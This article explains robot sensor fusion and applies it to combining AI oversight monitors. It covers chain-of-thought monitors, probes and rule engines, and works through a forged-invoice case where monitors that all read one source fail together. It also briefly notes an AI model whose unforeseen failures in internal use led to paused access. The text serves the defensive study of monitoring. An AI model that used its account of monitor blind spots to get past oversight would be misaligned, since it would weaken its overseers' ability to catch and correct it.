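# Robot sensor fusion as a model for combining AI monitors and evaluations

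## What is sensor fusion, and what would AI oversight combine?

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or decision. A self-driving car may measure distance with both lidar, which scans its surroundings with laser light, and radar. Lidar gives fine geometric detail at short and medium range, while radar works better at long range and in fog, rain or snow. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), explains why robots use several sensors. Every sensor has a limited range, field of view and resolution, and bad conditions often degrade its performance further. Sensors also drift out of calibration as they age, and sometimes one stops working altogether. A robot with several sensors may be able to keep working despite a weakness in any one of them.

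Many definitions of fusion require that combining sources improve the result. In *A Review on System Architectures for Sensor Fusion Applications*, Elmenreich adopts one that requires the combined information to be "in some sense better" than the separate sources could provide. Combining sources can also make the result worse, and these definitions leave no word for that. It is safer to use "fusion" for the combining alone and to measure whether it helps. Elmenreich also points out that the field has no generally accepted model of fusion, because the right design depends so heavily on the application. Engineers may combine raw data, features extracted from the data, or finished decisions.

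People who oversee AI systems have a similar problem. They run several imperfect checks on the same system, get conflicting results, and have to turn them into one decision. Experience from robotics might help, but this hypothesis needs to be tested against measurements on AI monitors.

### Redundant, complementary and cooperative sensors

*A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) credits the roboticist Hugh Durrant-Whyte with a classification based on how the sources relate to one another. Redundant sensors, which Gammelli and colleagues call "competitive", measure the same quantity, as two cameras do where their views overlap. Complementary sensors cover different parts of the scene, like two cameras pointing in different directions. Cooperative sensors together provide information that neither provides alone. The textbook example is a single camera paired with an inertial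 sensor, which measures acceleration. Images from one camera cannot distinguish a small movement past nearby objects from a large movement past distant ones, but adding the measured acceleration makes it possible to determine the scale.

Disagreement means something different for each type of sensor combination. If two redundant sensors give clearly different values, at least one is wrong. Two complementary sensors can differ and both be right. For example, one camera may show a pedestrian that another doesn't because they point at different sides of the street. A cooperative pair produces an answer that depends on both devices, so there may be no second answer to compare it with.

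### A robot inserts a peg

Inserting a peg into a hole is a standard but demanding task in robotic assembly. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) used metal workpieces with clearances of 1.5, 0.25 and 0.05 millimetres between peg and hole. The smallest is about the width of a fine human hair.

A camera can find the hole from a distance, but according to *Touch2Insert* (2026), its position estimate is too coarse for insertion at sub-millimetre accuracy, and other objects may block the view. The image may also barely change when a connector goes in, so *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026) describes vision alone as a poor guide to alignment, depth and contact. A force sensor at the robot's wrist provides the missing information once the peg touches something. It provides nothing useful before contact, so *Visual-Tactile Peg-in-Hole Assembly Learning from Peg-out-of-Hole Disassembly* (2026)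 rates force-based methods as ineffective during the approach.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Force Admittance Learning for Peg Insertion into a Movable Hole*, built a robot that pushes fasteners into a base while the base moves. The camera guides the approach. When the contact force passes a threshold, a force-based controller takes over and keeps the camera's latest position estimate as a reference. Two recovery rules cover the common failures:

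- If the camera loses track of the target, the robot retreats to a safe position until tracking returns.
- If the force exceeds a limit without the characteristic peak of a fastener engaging, the controller classes the attempt as a failure, lifts the arm and starts again.

The camera and the force sensor are complementary for most of the task. But during contact, both give information about how far the peg is off centre, so they become partly redundant and can conflict. For example, the camera's estimate may put the hole directly below the peg while a sideways force indicates that the peg is pressing against the rim.

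### An AI agent proposes a payment

The second example comes from *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026). An AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as producing text) works in a company's accounts department and proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. Several monitors check the proposal before the company pays. A monitor is any language model, fixed program or person that returns a score or verdict on what an AI system does.

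Suppose that an attacker has forged the invoice e-mail and put in a different bank account. Three strong language models that all rely on this e-mail will find that the payment matches it and approve the payment. Zanolini calls them "one monitor counted three times". Now suppose that each model reads a different independent source: the invoice, the company's own vendor record, or the supplier's web portal. The forgery misleads only the model that reads the invoice, and the other two find a mismatch. Unlike three models reading one source, these three sources are redundant in the robotic sense, since each is enough on its own to establish the right account number.

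The same agent might instead propose a change to the company's software. A test suite runs the new code, a scanner searches it for known dangerous patterns, a language model reads the change, and an engineer may review it too. These checks are mostly complementary. A passed test does not contradict a scanner warning, because the two examine different properties of the code.

### The signals available to AI oversight

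Action monitors are most like the payment example. They receive a proposed or completed action and some context. Zanolini's monitors determine whether the action runs. In AI control, the study of overseeing a possibly misaligned model with weaker monitors, the monitors usually output a suspicion score that is used to select cases for a person to audit.

Other monitors read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they act. These steps can reveal a plan that the action does not. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents this way, according to ScatterAI's newsletter summary, *OpenAI's Internal Coding Agents Are Already Being Monitored for Misalignment in Production* (2026). This monitoring is useful only to the extent that the written steps reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

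A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes while processing its input. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and it then scores new cases. It can fail when the new cases differ from the training examples.

A rule engine is a fixed program that applies explicit conditions, such as that the account number on a payment must match the one in the vendor record. Persuasive wording in the invoice has no effect on the result, but a falsified vendor record will make the program approve a payment it should reject.

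Human review is slower and costs more, so it is usually used through escalation, which means handing a case to a person, or to a more expensive check, instead of deciding it automatically. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention, and examines whether reviewers have the relevant information in time, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Adding a person does not by itself add an independent source. Even a competent reviewer lacks the relevant information if they get only a one-line summary of a payment.

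Pre-release evaluations differ from all of these because they test a model in prepared situations rather than judging its current action. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, notes that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real-world use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, OpenAI observed new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had missed, and paused access.

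Some of these signals may also be cooperative. If an agent discusses one supplier in its written reasoning but pays another, the reasoning and the payment can each look harmless alone, and the problem shows only when they are compared.

### Recall, false alarms and correlated errors

Two numbers describe how well a monitor does. Recall is the share of bad cases it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Either number alone is easy to perfect, because a monitor can reach full recall by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

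The table below uses invented counts for two monitors, A and B, that check 1,000 payments, 100 of which are fraudulent. It shows the fraudulent payments twice, once with independent errors and once with correlated errors, meaning that both monitors err on the same payments more often than they would if their errors were independent.

| Outcome | 100 frauds, independent errors | 100 frauds, correlated errors | 900 correct payments |
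|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 56 | 68 | 9 |
| Only A flags | 24 | 12 | 81 |
| Only B flags | 14 | 2 | 81 |
| Neither flags | 6 | 18 | 729 |

In both fraud columns, A catches 80 frauds and B catches 70, so their recall is 80% and 70%. Each flags 90 of the 900 correct payments, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Testing the monitors one at a time would show no difference between the two situations.

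If the company blocks every payment that at least one monitor flags, adding B to A raises the number of frauds caught from 80 to 94 when their errors are independent, but only from 80 to 82 when their errors are correlated. In both cases, the number of correct payments blocked rises from 90 to 171. A second monitor that reads the same invoice as the first could easily make correlated errors.

Zanolini reports the same quantities in terms of approvals and rejections. The unsafe-approval rate is the share of frauds that get through, or one minus recall. The false-rejection rate is the share of good payments not approved, including those escalated to a person. For joint errors, Zanolini uses the phi coefficient, a correlation that is 0 when two monitors are fooled independently and 1 when they are always fooled together. Phi is about 0.65 for the correlated column above.

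Real counts of this kind require someone to check cases that no monitor flagged. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI, describes an example in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. Human controllers sample both flagged and unflagged messages. Without the unflagged sample, they would have little idea of the agent's recall, because nobody would read the messages containing the threats it missed.

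### The proposed correspondence

That hazard analysis already uses the words "sensor" and "controller" for parts of an AI oversight system, so the vocabulary transfers fairly easily, but it is less clear whether the engineering does too. The table's third column gives a first assessment of each pairing.

| In the robot | In AI oversight | At the outset |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Monitor | Plausible |
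| Separate sensors with independent errors | Monitors that read different sources | Plausible, needs measuring |
| Position of the hole | Whether an action is unsafe or a model misaligned | Doubtful |
| Noise | Misjudgement | Doubtful |
| Faulty sensor | Fooled monitor | Doubtful |
| Safe stop | Blocked or escalated action | Partly plausible |

A safe stop and a blocked action both trade progress for safety. When Chen and colleagues' robot backs away from the base, it mainly loses time, but a blocked payment leaves a supplier unpaid, which may be what an attacker wants. The robot's problem clears up when the camera finds its target again, while a person often has to decide what to do about a blocked payment.

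Faulty sensors and fooled monitors fail for different reasons. A worn or blocked sensor has something physically wrong with it or in front of it. On Zanolini's definition, a monitor that approves a forged invoice is running its intended code, so checking the device would find no defect. The contrast is not absolute, since *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* lists deliberate countermeasures against one sensor among the situations in which fusion is useful. Still, an attacker who can choose the input can also choose which monitors fail.

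Random noise scatters sensor readings around the true value, so averaging many independent readings gives a closer estimate. A language model that misunderstands a contract clause may give the same wrong answer every time, and other models may give it too, so agreement between answers does not show that they are correct. Sensors also have persistent errors, called bias, but engineers can often estimate these by comparing readings with a known reference.

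The row about the hole's position is the most doubtful, and the others depend on it. Durrant-Whyte's course notes, *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (2001), list three essential components of any fusion problem: a state of the world whose true value is unknown, a model of how observations depend on that state, and a rule for getting from observations to a decision. The hole meets the first condition because it has a position in millimetres whether or not any sensor finds it. Some oversight questions meet it too. Zanolini calls a check factual if every correct monitor would eventually return the same verdict, such as whether the payee and amount match the order, whereas correct monitors may legitimately disagree on a judgement.

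Even in the payment example, the monitors settle only a narrow factual question, whether the payment matches the request and the records. A payment requested from a hacked employee's account can match all of them and still be fraudulent. A proposed code change is harder to judge, because reasonable engineers differ over how much risk is acceptable. There may be no agreed measure at all of whether a whole model is "misaligned". To calculate recall from the table of counts, someone first had to sort the 1,000 payments into fraudulent and correct. It is not clear who could do the same sorting for misalignment, or by what test.

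## How do early, feature-level and decision-level fusion work in a robot?

A robot that uses a camera and a force sensor to find the hole for a peg can combine the two at three stages. Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data. Feature-level fusion first condenses each sensor's data into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises them, and then combines the vectors. In decision-level fusion, a separate program for each sensor produces a verdict, such as "the peg is jammed", and the robot combines the verdicts. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division for networks of sensors that report to a central computer. Combining later leaves less data to transmit and align, but also less information to work with.

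### Early fusion: averaging two readings

Suppose the camera and a force probe both measure the position of the hole's centre along one axis. The camera reads 10.0 mm, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its random error) of 2 mm. The probe touches the rim and reads 13.0 mm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. This is the simplest case to calculate because both measurements are in the same units. The camera's measurement isn't raw data, since software first had to find the hole in an image, but the same arithmetic applies to raw distances from two laser rangefinders.

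Call the readings z₁ and z₂, their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the true position x. Assume that both errors follow a normal distribution around zero and are independent. The probability of getting reading z₁ when the hole is at x is then proportional to exp(−(z₁ − x)²/2σ₁²), and likewise for z₂. Independence means that the two probabilities multiply, so their exponents add. The most likely position is therefore the x that minimises

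(z₁ − x)²/σ₁² + (z₂ − x)²/σ₂²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the inverse-variance average, in which each reading's weight is one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

x̂ = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The product of the two curves is itself a normal curve, and its variance is 1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

In the example, the camera's weight is 1/4 and the probe's is 1. The fused position is (10.0 × 0.25 + 13.0 × 1)/1.25 = 12.4 mm. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the standard deviation is 0.89 mm, slightly lower than the probe's 1 mm.

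The variance formula does not use the readings. If both sensors had read 12.4 mm, the standard deviation would still be 0.89 mm. If the probe had read 30 mm, the fused position would be 26.0 mm, with the same standard deviation. But the two readings would then be 20 mm apart, and random error typically separates them by about 2.2 mm, so at least one sensor would almost certainly be faulty. Including a faulty reading is one way a fused estimate can be worse than a single sensor's.

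### The Kalman filter repeats the average

The Kalman filter is the standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time. It keeps a current estimate with variance P. When a new reading z with variance R arrives, the filter computes a gain K and updates both the estimate and its variance:

K = P/(P + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (z − old estimate)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

With the camera's reading as the old estimate, K is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The new estimate is 10.0 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 12.4 mm and the new variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. These are the same values as before because the update is the inverse-variance average in a different form. Durrant-Whyte derives this single-quantity version from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The estimate and its variance hold all the relevant information from the earlier readings, so the robot can delete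 those readings.

Between readings, the filter also predicts how the hole will move. If the expected movement is 5 mm with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, the filter shifts its estimate by 5 mm and adds 0.25 (0.5 squared) to the variance, raising it from 0.8 to 1.05. Without this step, the variance could only shrink, and after enough readings the filter would hardly respond to new ones.

### Early fusion needs aligned data

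The average makes sense only if both numbers describe the same thing in the same coordinates at the same time. A camera locates the hole relative to its own lens, and the probe locates it relative to the robot's wrist. If the robot's record of the camera's position is off by 2 mm, every camera reading is off by 2 mm, and taking more readings won't reduce the error. The manipulation system PerAct merges colour and depth images from several viewpoints into one three-dimensional grid. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that calibration and reconstruction errors can shift the positions PerAct selects for the gripper.

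Timing causes similar errors. If the base moves at 50 mm per second and the latest image is 40 milliseconds old, the hole has moved 2 mm since the image was taken. The simplest solution is to slow the force sensor to the camera's rate, but this makes the robot respond late to contact. Chen and colleagues instead let each sensor run at its own rate. Their estimator penalizes position estimates that differ from the position expected after the robot's latest movement, which links readings taken at different times.

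The robot also has to determine whether both sensors found the same hole, a problem called data association. If the probe touches the rim of a neighbouring hole, the average of the two measurements will fall between the holes, where there may be nothing. The number of possible matchings grows quickly with the number of holes and images. By Castanedo's formula, three holes tracked through five images allow 1,296 combinations, only one of which is correct.

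Castanedo calls sending all raw measurements to one processor theoretically optimal if alignment and association are correct and the transfer takes negligible time, but adds that real systems typically don't meet these conditions. The theoretical advantage comes from combining the data before any of it is discarded. The inverse-variance average then discards the gap between the readings. That gap contains no further information about the hole's position if the assumptions about the errors are right, but it may be the best evidence that they are wrong.

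### Feature-level fusion: one encoder for each sensor

A robot cannot average an image with a force measurement, so feature-level fusion gives each sensor its own encoder, a neural network that turns the sensor's data into a feature vector. Another network combines the vectors and often outputs the robot's next movement without explicitly estimating the hole's position.

*Making Sense of Vision and Touch* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for inserting pegs with about 2 mm of clearance. One encoder turns a camera image of 128 × 128 pixels into 128 numbers. Another turns the last 32 force readings, each with six components, into 64 numbers, and a third turns the position and velocity of the robot's hand into 32. The system joins these outputs into one list of 224 numbers, which a small network compresses to 128. The policy, which chooses the robot's movements, receives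 only these 128 numbers.

The encoders have nearly half a million adjustable parameters, so they need a lot of training data. To avoid labelling the data by hand, the researchers trained the network to predict how the image would change after the next movement and whether the robot would make contact. They also shifted some recordings in time and trained the network to tell whether the sensor streams still matched. The robot needed 90 to 120 minutes to collect the 100,000 training examples.

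Combining complementary sensors gave a large benefit in simulation. The full system completed nearly 80% of insertions, while versions without the camera, the force sensor or both completed fewer than 5%. The version without force sensing got the peg into the hole about half the time but rarely to the bottom.

### Four ways to combine features

**Concatenation** places the vectors end to end, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues did. The next layer always receives every number and has to learn from the training data when each one is useful. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 53 recent robot-learning systems that use touch or force, and lists only two under simple concatenation. One, MFMIL, combines camera images, touch-sensor images and the position of the robot's hand.

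**Gating** multiplies a sensor's features by numbers between 0 and 1 that a small network calculates from the current state of the task. While the peg is moving through the air, the force sensor's features are mostly noise, so a well-trained gate stays near 0 and moves toward 1 on contact. Shan and colleagues list FoAR, which uses cameras and a wrist force sensor, as one system that does this.

**Cross-attention** lets the features of one sensor select among those of another. The network computes queries Q from, say, the camera features, and keys K and values V from the touch features. It then calculates

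softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of the vectors. Each query is compared with every key, the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A simple gate could only turn the whole touch signal up or down, whereas attention can give more weight to one part of the fingertip than another. The insertion system in Lee, Grimaldi and Yu (2026), *Symmetry-Aware Fusion of Vision and Tactile Sensing via Bilateral Force Priors*, works this way, with queries from a wrist camera and keys and values from the touch sensors.

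A **mixture-of-experts** layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each feature vector. The layer adds up the selected experts' outputs, weighted by the router's scores. In principle, one expert can specialise in the approach and another in contact. ForceVLA uses such a layer to add wrist-force measurements to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into movements.

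Some systems use several of these layers together. Many also use a simpler operation called FiLM, in which the sensor features determine how much to scale and shift the numbers the policy uses to produce its movements.

Lee, Grimaldi and Yu compared three of the methods on a simulated insertion task. The figures are averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Input and fusion layer | Successful insertions |
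|---|---|
| Touch alone | 91.4% ± 5.5 |
| Camera alone | 93.2% ± 2.0 |
| Both, concatenated | 93.0% ± 1.4 |
| Both, gated | 94.5% ± 2.7 |
| Both, cross-attention | 96.2% ± 1.0 |

Concatenating the two did no better than using the camera alone. Gating scored 1.3 points higher than the camera alone, less than the variation between runs. Cross-attention gained 3 points, the only clear improvement, though there were only three runs. That network also had an extra attention layer relating the left and right fingers' signals, so the gain may not be entirely due to cross-attention.

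The way force data enter the system had a larger effect in ForceVLA. Gao and colleagues report an average success rate of 60.5% across five contact tasks, compared with 37.3% without force readings. Adding the same readings to the robot's own position data gave a rate of only 40.2%.

How often the features reach the policy also matters. A standard Diffusion Policy, a common type of learned controller, plans a short sequence of movements and carries it out without checking new readings. Gao and colleagues describe tests on peeling, wiping and two-armed lifting in which adding touch to such a policy made little difference. The robot couldn't react to what it felt until the sequence was over. Reactive Diffusion Policy, which plans once or twice a second but corrects each plan 24 times a second using touch or force readings, did better on all three tasks.

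### What the features leave out

Fusion cannot use information that an encoder has already dropped. Lee, Zhu and colleagues' force encoder, for example, receives only the last 32 milliseconds of readings, so a bump from half a second earlier cannot influence the policy through it. A second problem, which Shan and colleagues explain, is that vision or language may dominate training because it predicts the right movement most of the time, leaving the robot with poorly trained touch features for the few moments when they matter. One remedy, used by ReTac-ACT, another system in their survey, is to train the encoder so that another network can reconstruct the original touch signal from its features, which makes the encoder less likely to drop detail.

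A trained network can learn corrections that an inverse-variance average can't make, because the average assumes that the camera's errors scatter around zero. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained a policy in simulation to use a target position and fingertip forces, then tested it on a real robot with biased hole positions. Force feedback raised the success rate and lowered the peak contact forces, because the forces indicated which way to correct. But neither this policy nor the one built by Lee, Zhu and colleagues produces separate estimates from the camera and force data for an engineer to compare when an insertion fails.

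### Decision-level fusion: adding up the evidence

Now suppose the robot only needs to know whether the peg has jammed. Three detectors each output yes or no. One uses the camera image, another uses the contact force, and the third uses the joint sensors to check whether the peg is still moving down. Their outputs must refer to the same insertion at about the same time, but they don't need common coordinates. The robot instead needs each detector's past recall r and false-alarm rate f.

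Z. Chair and Pramod Varshney published the best rule for combining such answers in 1986. A jam produces a flag with probability r and a normal insertion produces one with probability f, so a flag multiplies the odds of a jam by r/f. If the detector stays silent, the odds change by a factor of (1 − r)/(1 − f). Provided the detectors' errors are independent, the factors of all the detectors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

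log odds of a jam = log(P₁/P₀) + Σ log(r/f) over detectors that flag + Σ log((1 − r)/(1 − f)) over detectors that do not

P₁ is the share of insertions that jam, and P₀ is the share that do not. The robot stops if the total exceeds a threshold, which is 0 if a missed jam and a needless stop are equally bad. The terms in the sums are log-likelihood ratios, and each weights one detector's answer. The table gives them for some invented track records.

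| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Weight of a flag | Weight of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 95% | 5% | +2.94 | −2.94 |
| Camera | 70% | 20% | +1.25 | −0.98 |
| Joint sensors | 70% | 20% | +1.25 | −0.98 |

If half of all insertions jam, the first term is 0. When the camera and joint detectors flag a jam but the force detector does not, the total is 1.25 + 1.25 − 2.94 = −0.44, so the robot continues despite the two-to-one vote for stopping. If only one insertion in ten jams, the first term is −2.20, and even a flag from the force detector does not stop the robot unless another detector also flags a jam.

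The rule can also account for what each sensor is good at. Durrant-Whyte gives an example with two sensors that identify targets. The first detects targets well but can't distinguish type 1 from type 2, while the second distinguishes the types well but often misses targets. If the first reports type 1 and the second reports type 2, the combined probability of type 2 is 69%. The apparent conflict disappears because the first sensor's report is good evidence only that a target is there.

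Multiplying likelihoods also produces the inverse-variance weighted average when the readings are normally distributed, and it produces a weighted vote when the sensors give yes-or-no answers. Durrant-Whyte calls the general method the independent likelihood pool. It requires only that the sensors' errors be independent once the true state is fixed. Their answers will still be related, because good detectors all tend to flag real jams.

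### Voting is a special case

If all n detectors have the same recall and the same false-alarm rate, every flag has the same weight, and only the number of flags, k, matters. The sum becomes

log(P₁/P₀) + k log(r/f) + (n − k) log((1 − r)/(1 − f))

If r is greater than f, the total rises with every extra flag, so the best rule is to stop when k reaches some fixed number. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) calls this a k-out-of-n rule. Examples include stopping on any single flag, on a majority, or only on unanimity.

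The best number of flags depends on how common jams are and how bad each mistake is. Take three detectors with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If half of all insertions jam and a missed jam is as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop when two detectors flag a jam. If only one insertion in a hundred jams, it should stop only when all three do. If a missed jam is then a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, the best number is two again. So a majority vote is the best rule only under particular conditions, and whether it beats the best single detector is a separate question.

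### What the rule needs and what verdicts discard

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists the inputs the Chair–Varshney rule requires: each sensor's performance, the prior probabilities of the possible states and the costs of errors. Engineers have to measure sensor performance on cases where they know the right answer. If they overestimate a sensor's reliability, the rule gives that sensor too much weight.

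Independent errors are harder to secure. A film of oil on the peg might hide the rim from the camera and reduce the sideways force, making both detectors miss the same jam. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated errors. The extended rule uses a correlation coefficient for every pair of detectors, every group of three and so on, and reduces to the original when all of these are zero. Three detectors require four coefficients for jams and another four for normal insertions. Ten detectors require 1,013 for each, far more than anyone could estimate from a modest number of jams.

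Abdelkader and colleagues stress that even when every condition holds, the rule is optimal only for the information left in the verdicts. If the force detector flags anything above 5 newtons, readings of 5.1 and 50 newtons produce the same flag, although the second is much stronger evidence of a jam. Abdelkader and colleagues call such yes-or-no reports hard decisions. Soft decisions report a score instead, such as a probability or a log-likelihood ratio, and generally perform better, especially when the signal is weak. But the scores have to be calibrated. If one detector's "90%" is right 90% of the time and another's only 60%, treating them as equals would give the second too much influence. Between hard and soft decisions, a detector can report one of a few confidence levels, or report nothing when its reading falls in an uncertain range.

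The result also depends on the detectors' own thresholds. Choosing the thresholds and the combining rule together would be ideal, but is rarely practical. Viswanathan and Varshney count 168 candidate rules for four yes-or-no detectors and 7,581 for five, and the best thresholds have to be found for each rule. Intuition can also mislead, because identical sensors should sometimes use different thresholds. Still, Viswanathan and Varshney conclude that good processing at the sensors can keep performance close to that of central processing.

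Robots also combine verdicts more informally. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot concludes that it has grasped an object only if the gripper's width, the load and the camera image all agree, which amounts to a unanimity rule. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) uses separate visual and tactile verifiers to guide a robot inserting a peg with about 1 mm of clearance. The visual verifier's instruction specifies the target hole, while the tactile verifier's is just "insert the peg". The two checks are largely complementary, since a peg can slide smoothly into the wrong hole.

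### Dasarathy's scheme and why the labels blur

The three levels describe only the inputs to fusion, not the outputs. Belur Dasarathy, who called data, feature and decision a "now well known triplet" in *Sensor fusion potential exploitation* (1997), classified fusion by both its inputs and its outputs. In Electronic Design's *Sensor Fusion Brings System Inputs Together*, Dasarathy explains that this avoids ambiguity because the inputs and outputs can be at different levels. Castanedo lists the five resulting categories, shown here with examples from the peg task.

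| Input → output | Example |
|---|---|
| Data → data | Merge several noisy images of the base into a cleaner one |
| Data → feature | Calculate the depth of the rim from two camera images |
| Feature → feature | Refine the camera's hole position using the contact point |
| Feature → decision | Decide from position and force features whether the peg is jammed |
| Decision → decision | Combine three jam verdicts into one |

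Under this scheme, averaging the camera's 10.0 mm position with the probe's reading is, strictly, feature-to-feature fusion, because software extracted that position from an image. If the camera measured distance directly, the same formula would be data-to-data fusion, so the formula alone does not determine the level.

These labels are even harder to apply to neural networks. Gao and colleagues classify PaLM-E, a language model that also controls robots, as early fusion because images and robot states enter the model together. But encoders have already processed the images by then, so it is feature-level fusion under the definitions used here. Each layer of a network transforms the previous layer's output, so there is no clear point at which data become features. Attention can also mix data from different sensors again at every layer. Similarly, a detector's soft score is in one sense a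 decision, but a network that takes twenty such scores as input can treat them like any other features.

Training detectors together also blurs the distinction between fusion levels. An engineer can measure the recall and false-alarm rate of each of three separately built jam detectors. If the engineer instead trains them together so that only the combined answer has to be right, one detector may come to rely on another to correct its mistakes. Its output still has the form of a verdict but may be inaccurate on its own. For such systems, the fusion level is less informative than which data each part receives, whether its output means anything by itself, and whether an engineer can test or replace it without retraining the rest.

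## Why can a fused estimate be worse when sensors disagree?

A robot usually locates a hole better with both a camera and a force probe than with either alone, but in some conditions it would do better to ignore one of them. In *Robust Sensor Fusion*, Movellan and Mineiro (1998) use the term "catastrophic fusion" for a combined system that does worse than one of its components alone. They consider avoiding this the minimum for any reasonable fusion method.

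Fusion gives smaller errors on average, but a fused estimate can still be worse than a single sensor's reading on a given attempt. In the earlier example, the camera and probe have standard deviations of 2 mm and 1 mm. Even if both work exactly as assumed, the probe's reading is closer to the hole than the fused position is in about 42% of attempts, so one bad result does not show that the method is failing.

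A fused system can do worse on average because a sensor is used outside the conditions it was built for, two sensors share information, the combining rule discards the conflict between sensors, or a trained network makes little use of one sensor.

### A sensor outside its working conditions

Suppose glare on the metal leads the camera's software to mistake a scratch for the hole, so that the camera reads 2.0 mm instead of 10.0 mm. The probe still reads 13.0 mm. The inverse-variance average is now

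(2.0 × 0.25 + 13.0 × 1)/1.25 = 10.8 mm

The stated standard deviation is still 0.89 mm. If the hole is near 13 mm, the fused position is about 2 mm off and the robot will press the peg into solid metal, even though the probe alone would have been accurate enough.

The camera has a fifth of the total weight whatever it reads, so each millimetre of camera error moves the fused position by 0.2 mm, however large the error is. If the camera has a constant error of b, the mean squared error of the fused position is 0.8 + (0.2b)², compared with 1 for the probe. Fusion is worse than the probe alone once b exceeds √5, or about 2.2 mm. For any two sensors the threshold is √(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is also the typical gap between their readings when both are working properly, so a harmful error can look like ordinary disagreement.

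Much larger errors are easier to notice, but they can do even more damage when the robot has to choose between alternatives. Movellan and Mineiro analyse a system that identifies a spoken word from sound and from video of the speaker's lips. Each word w has a prototype μ(w), the reading it would produce without noise. If the errors are normally distributed and the words equally common, the standard rule picks the word that minimises

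‖xₐ − μₐ(w)‖²/σₐ² + ‖xᵥ − μᵥ(w)‖²/σᵥ²

where xₐ and xᵥ are the audio and video readings and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two points. This is the same sum of squares that produced the inverse-variance average, except that only a few answers are allowed. The influence of the video reading is the derivative of its term, 2(xᵥ − μᵥ(w))/σᵥ², which grows in proportion to the distance from the prototype.

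The choice between two words depends on the difference between their sums. For a single number x and prototypes m₁ and m₂, one sensor contributes

(x − m₁)² − (x − m₂)² = 2(m₂ − m₁)(x − (m₁ + m₂)/2)

This is a straight line in x, so the contribution keeps growing as the reading moves away from both prototypes.

Suppose the base has two holes, at 10 mm and 14 mm, and the robot has to decide which is under the peg. Dividing each sensor's difference by 2σ² gives its evidence as log odds, where a positive number favours the hole at 10 mm.

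| Reading | Log odds for the hole at 10 mm |
|---|---|
| Probe reads 13.5 mm | −6 |
| Camera reads 10.0 mm | +2 |
| Camera reads 2.0 mm | +10 |

If the camera reads 10.0 mm, the total is −4 and the robot follows the probe, which is more accurate. If the camera reads 2.0 mm, the total is +4 and the robot chooses the other hole, because the rule gives that hole odds of about 55 to 1. A camera reading 8 mm from the nearest hole should raise doubts about the camera, but the rule gives it five times as much weight as a reading exactly on a hole. This happens because the rule uses only the ratio between the two holes' likelihoods. Both holes are very unlikely to produce a reading of 2.0 mm, but the normal curve falls so steeply that the farther hole is about 22,000 times less likely to do so than the nearer one.

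Movellan and Mineiro tested the rule on two simulated channels, labelled audio and video, with two equally likely words. They added a random error to the video reading, controlled its size with a factor k that ranged from 0 to 5, and drew 10,000 samples for each value of k. Each reading had 2 numbers in one version and 100 in the other. When the video error was large, the standard rule did worse than the theoretical limit for audio alone, but a corrected rule that reduces the influence of far-off readings largely avoided the loss.

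They then built a real recogniser for the spoken digits one to four. Twelve students said each digit twice, which gave 96 recordings. They trained the recogniser on clean recordings of eleven speakers and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this for every speaker. They covered part of the test images with a grey patch. Using audio alone, the recogniser identified 95.8% of the digits.

| Share of the image covered | Video alone | Clean audio plus this video |
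|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 89.6% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 81.3% |
| 60% | 32.3% | 77.1% |
| 80% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| 100% | 25.0% | 61.5% |

Combining clean video with audio worked better than audio alone, but covering 20% of the image made the combination clearly worse. The lower half of the table is the best evidence that the video's influence grows as it gets worse. Once the patch covers 40% of the image, video alone scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it has almost no information left to lose, but the combined score falls another 20 points as the patch grows further. The researchers had already multiplied the video's contribution by 0.18, the best value in their earlier tests, and this low fixed weight did not prevent the drop.

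Fusion also did worse than clean video alone when car noise drowned out the speech completely, scoring 70.8% against 86.5%. But fusion often helped when both channels were only moderately degraded. With a tenth of the image covered and fairly loud car noise, video alone scored 74.0%, audio alone 65.6% and the two together 79.2%.

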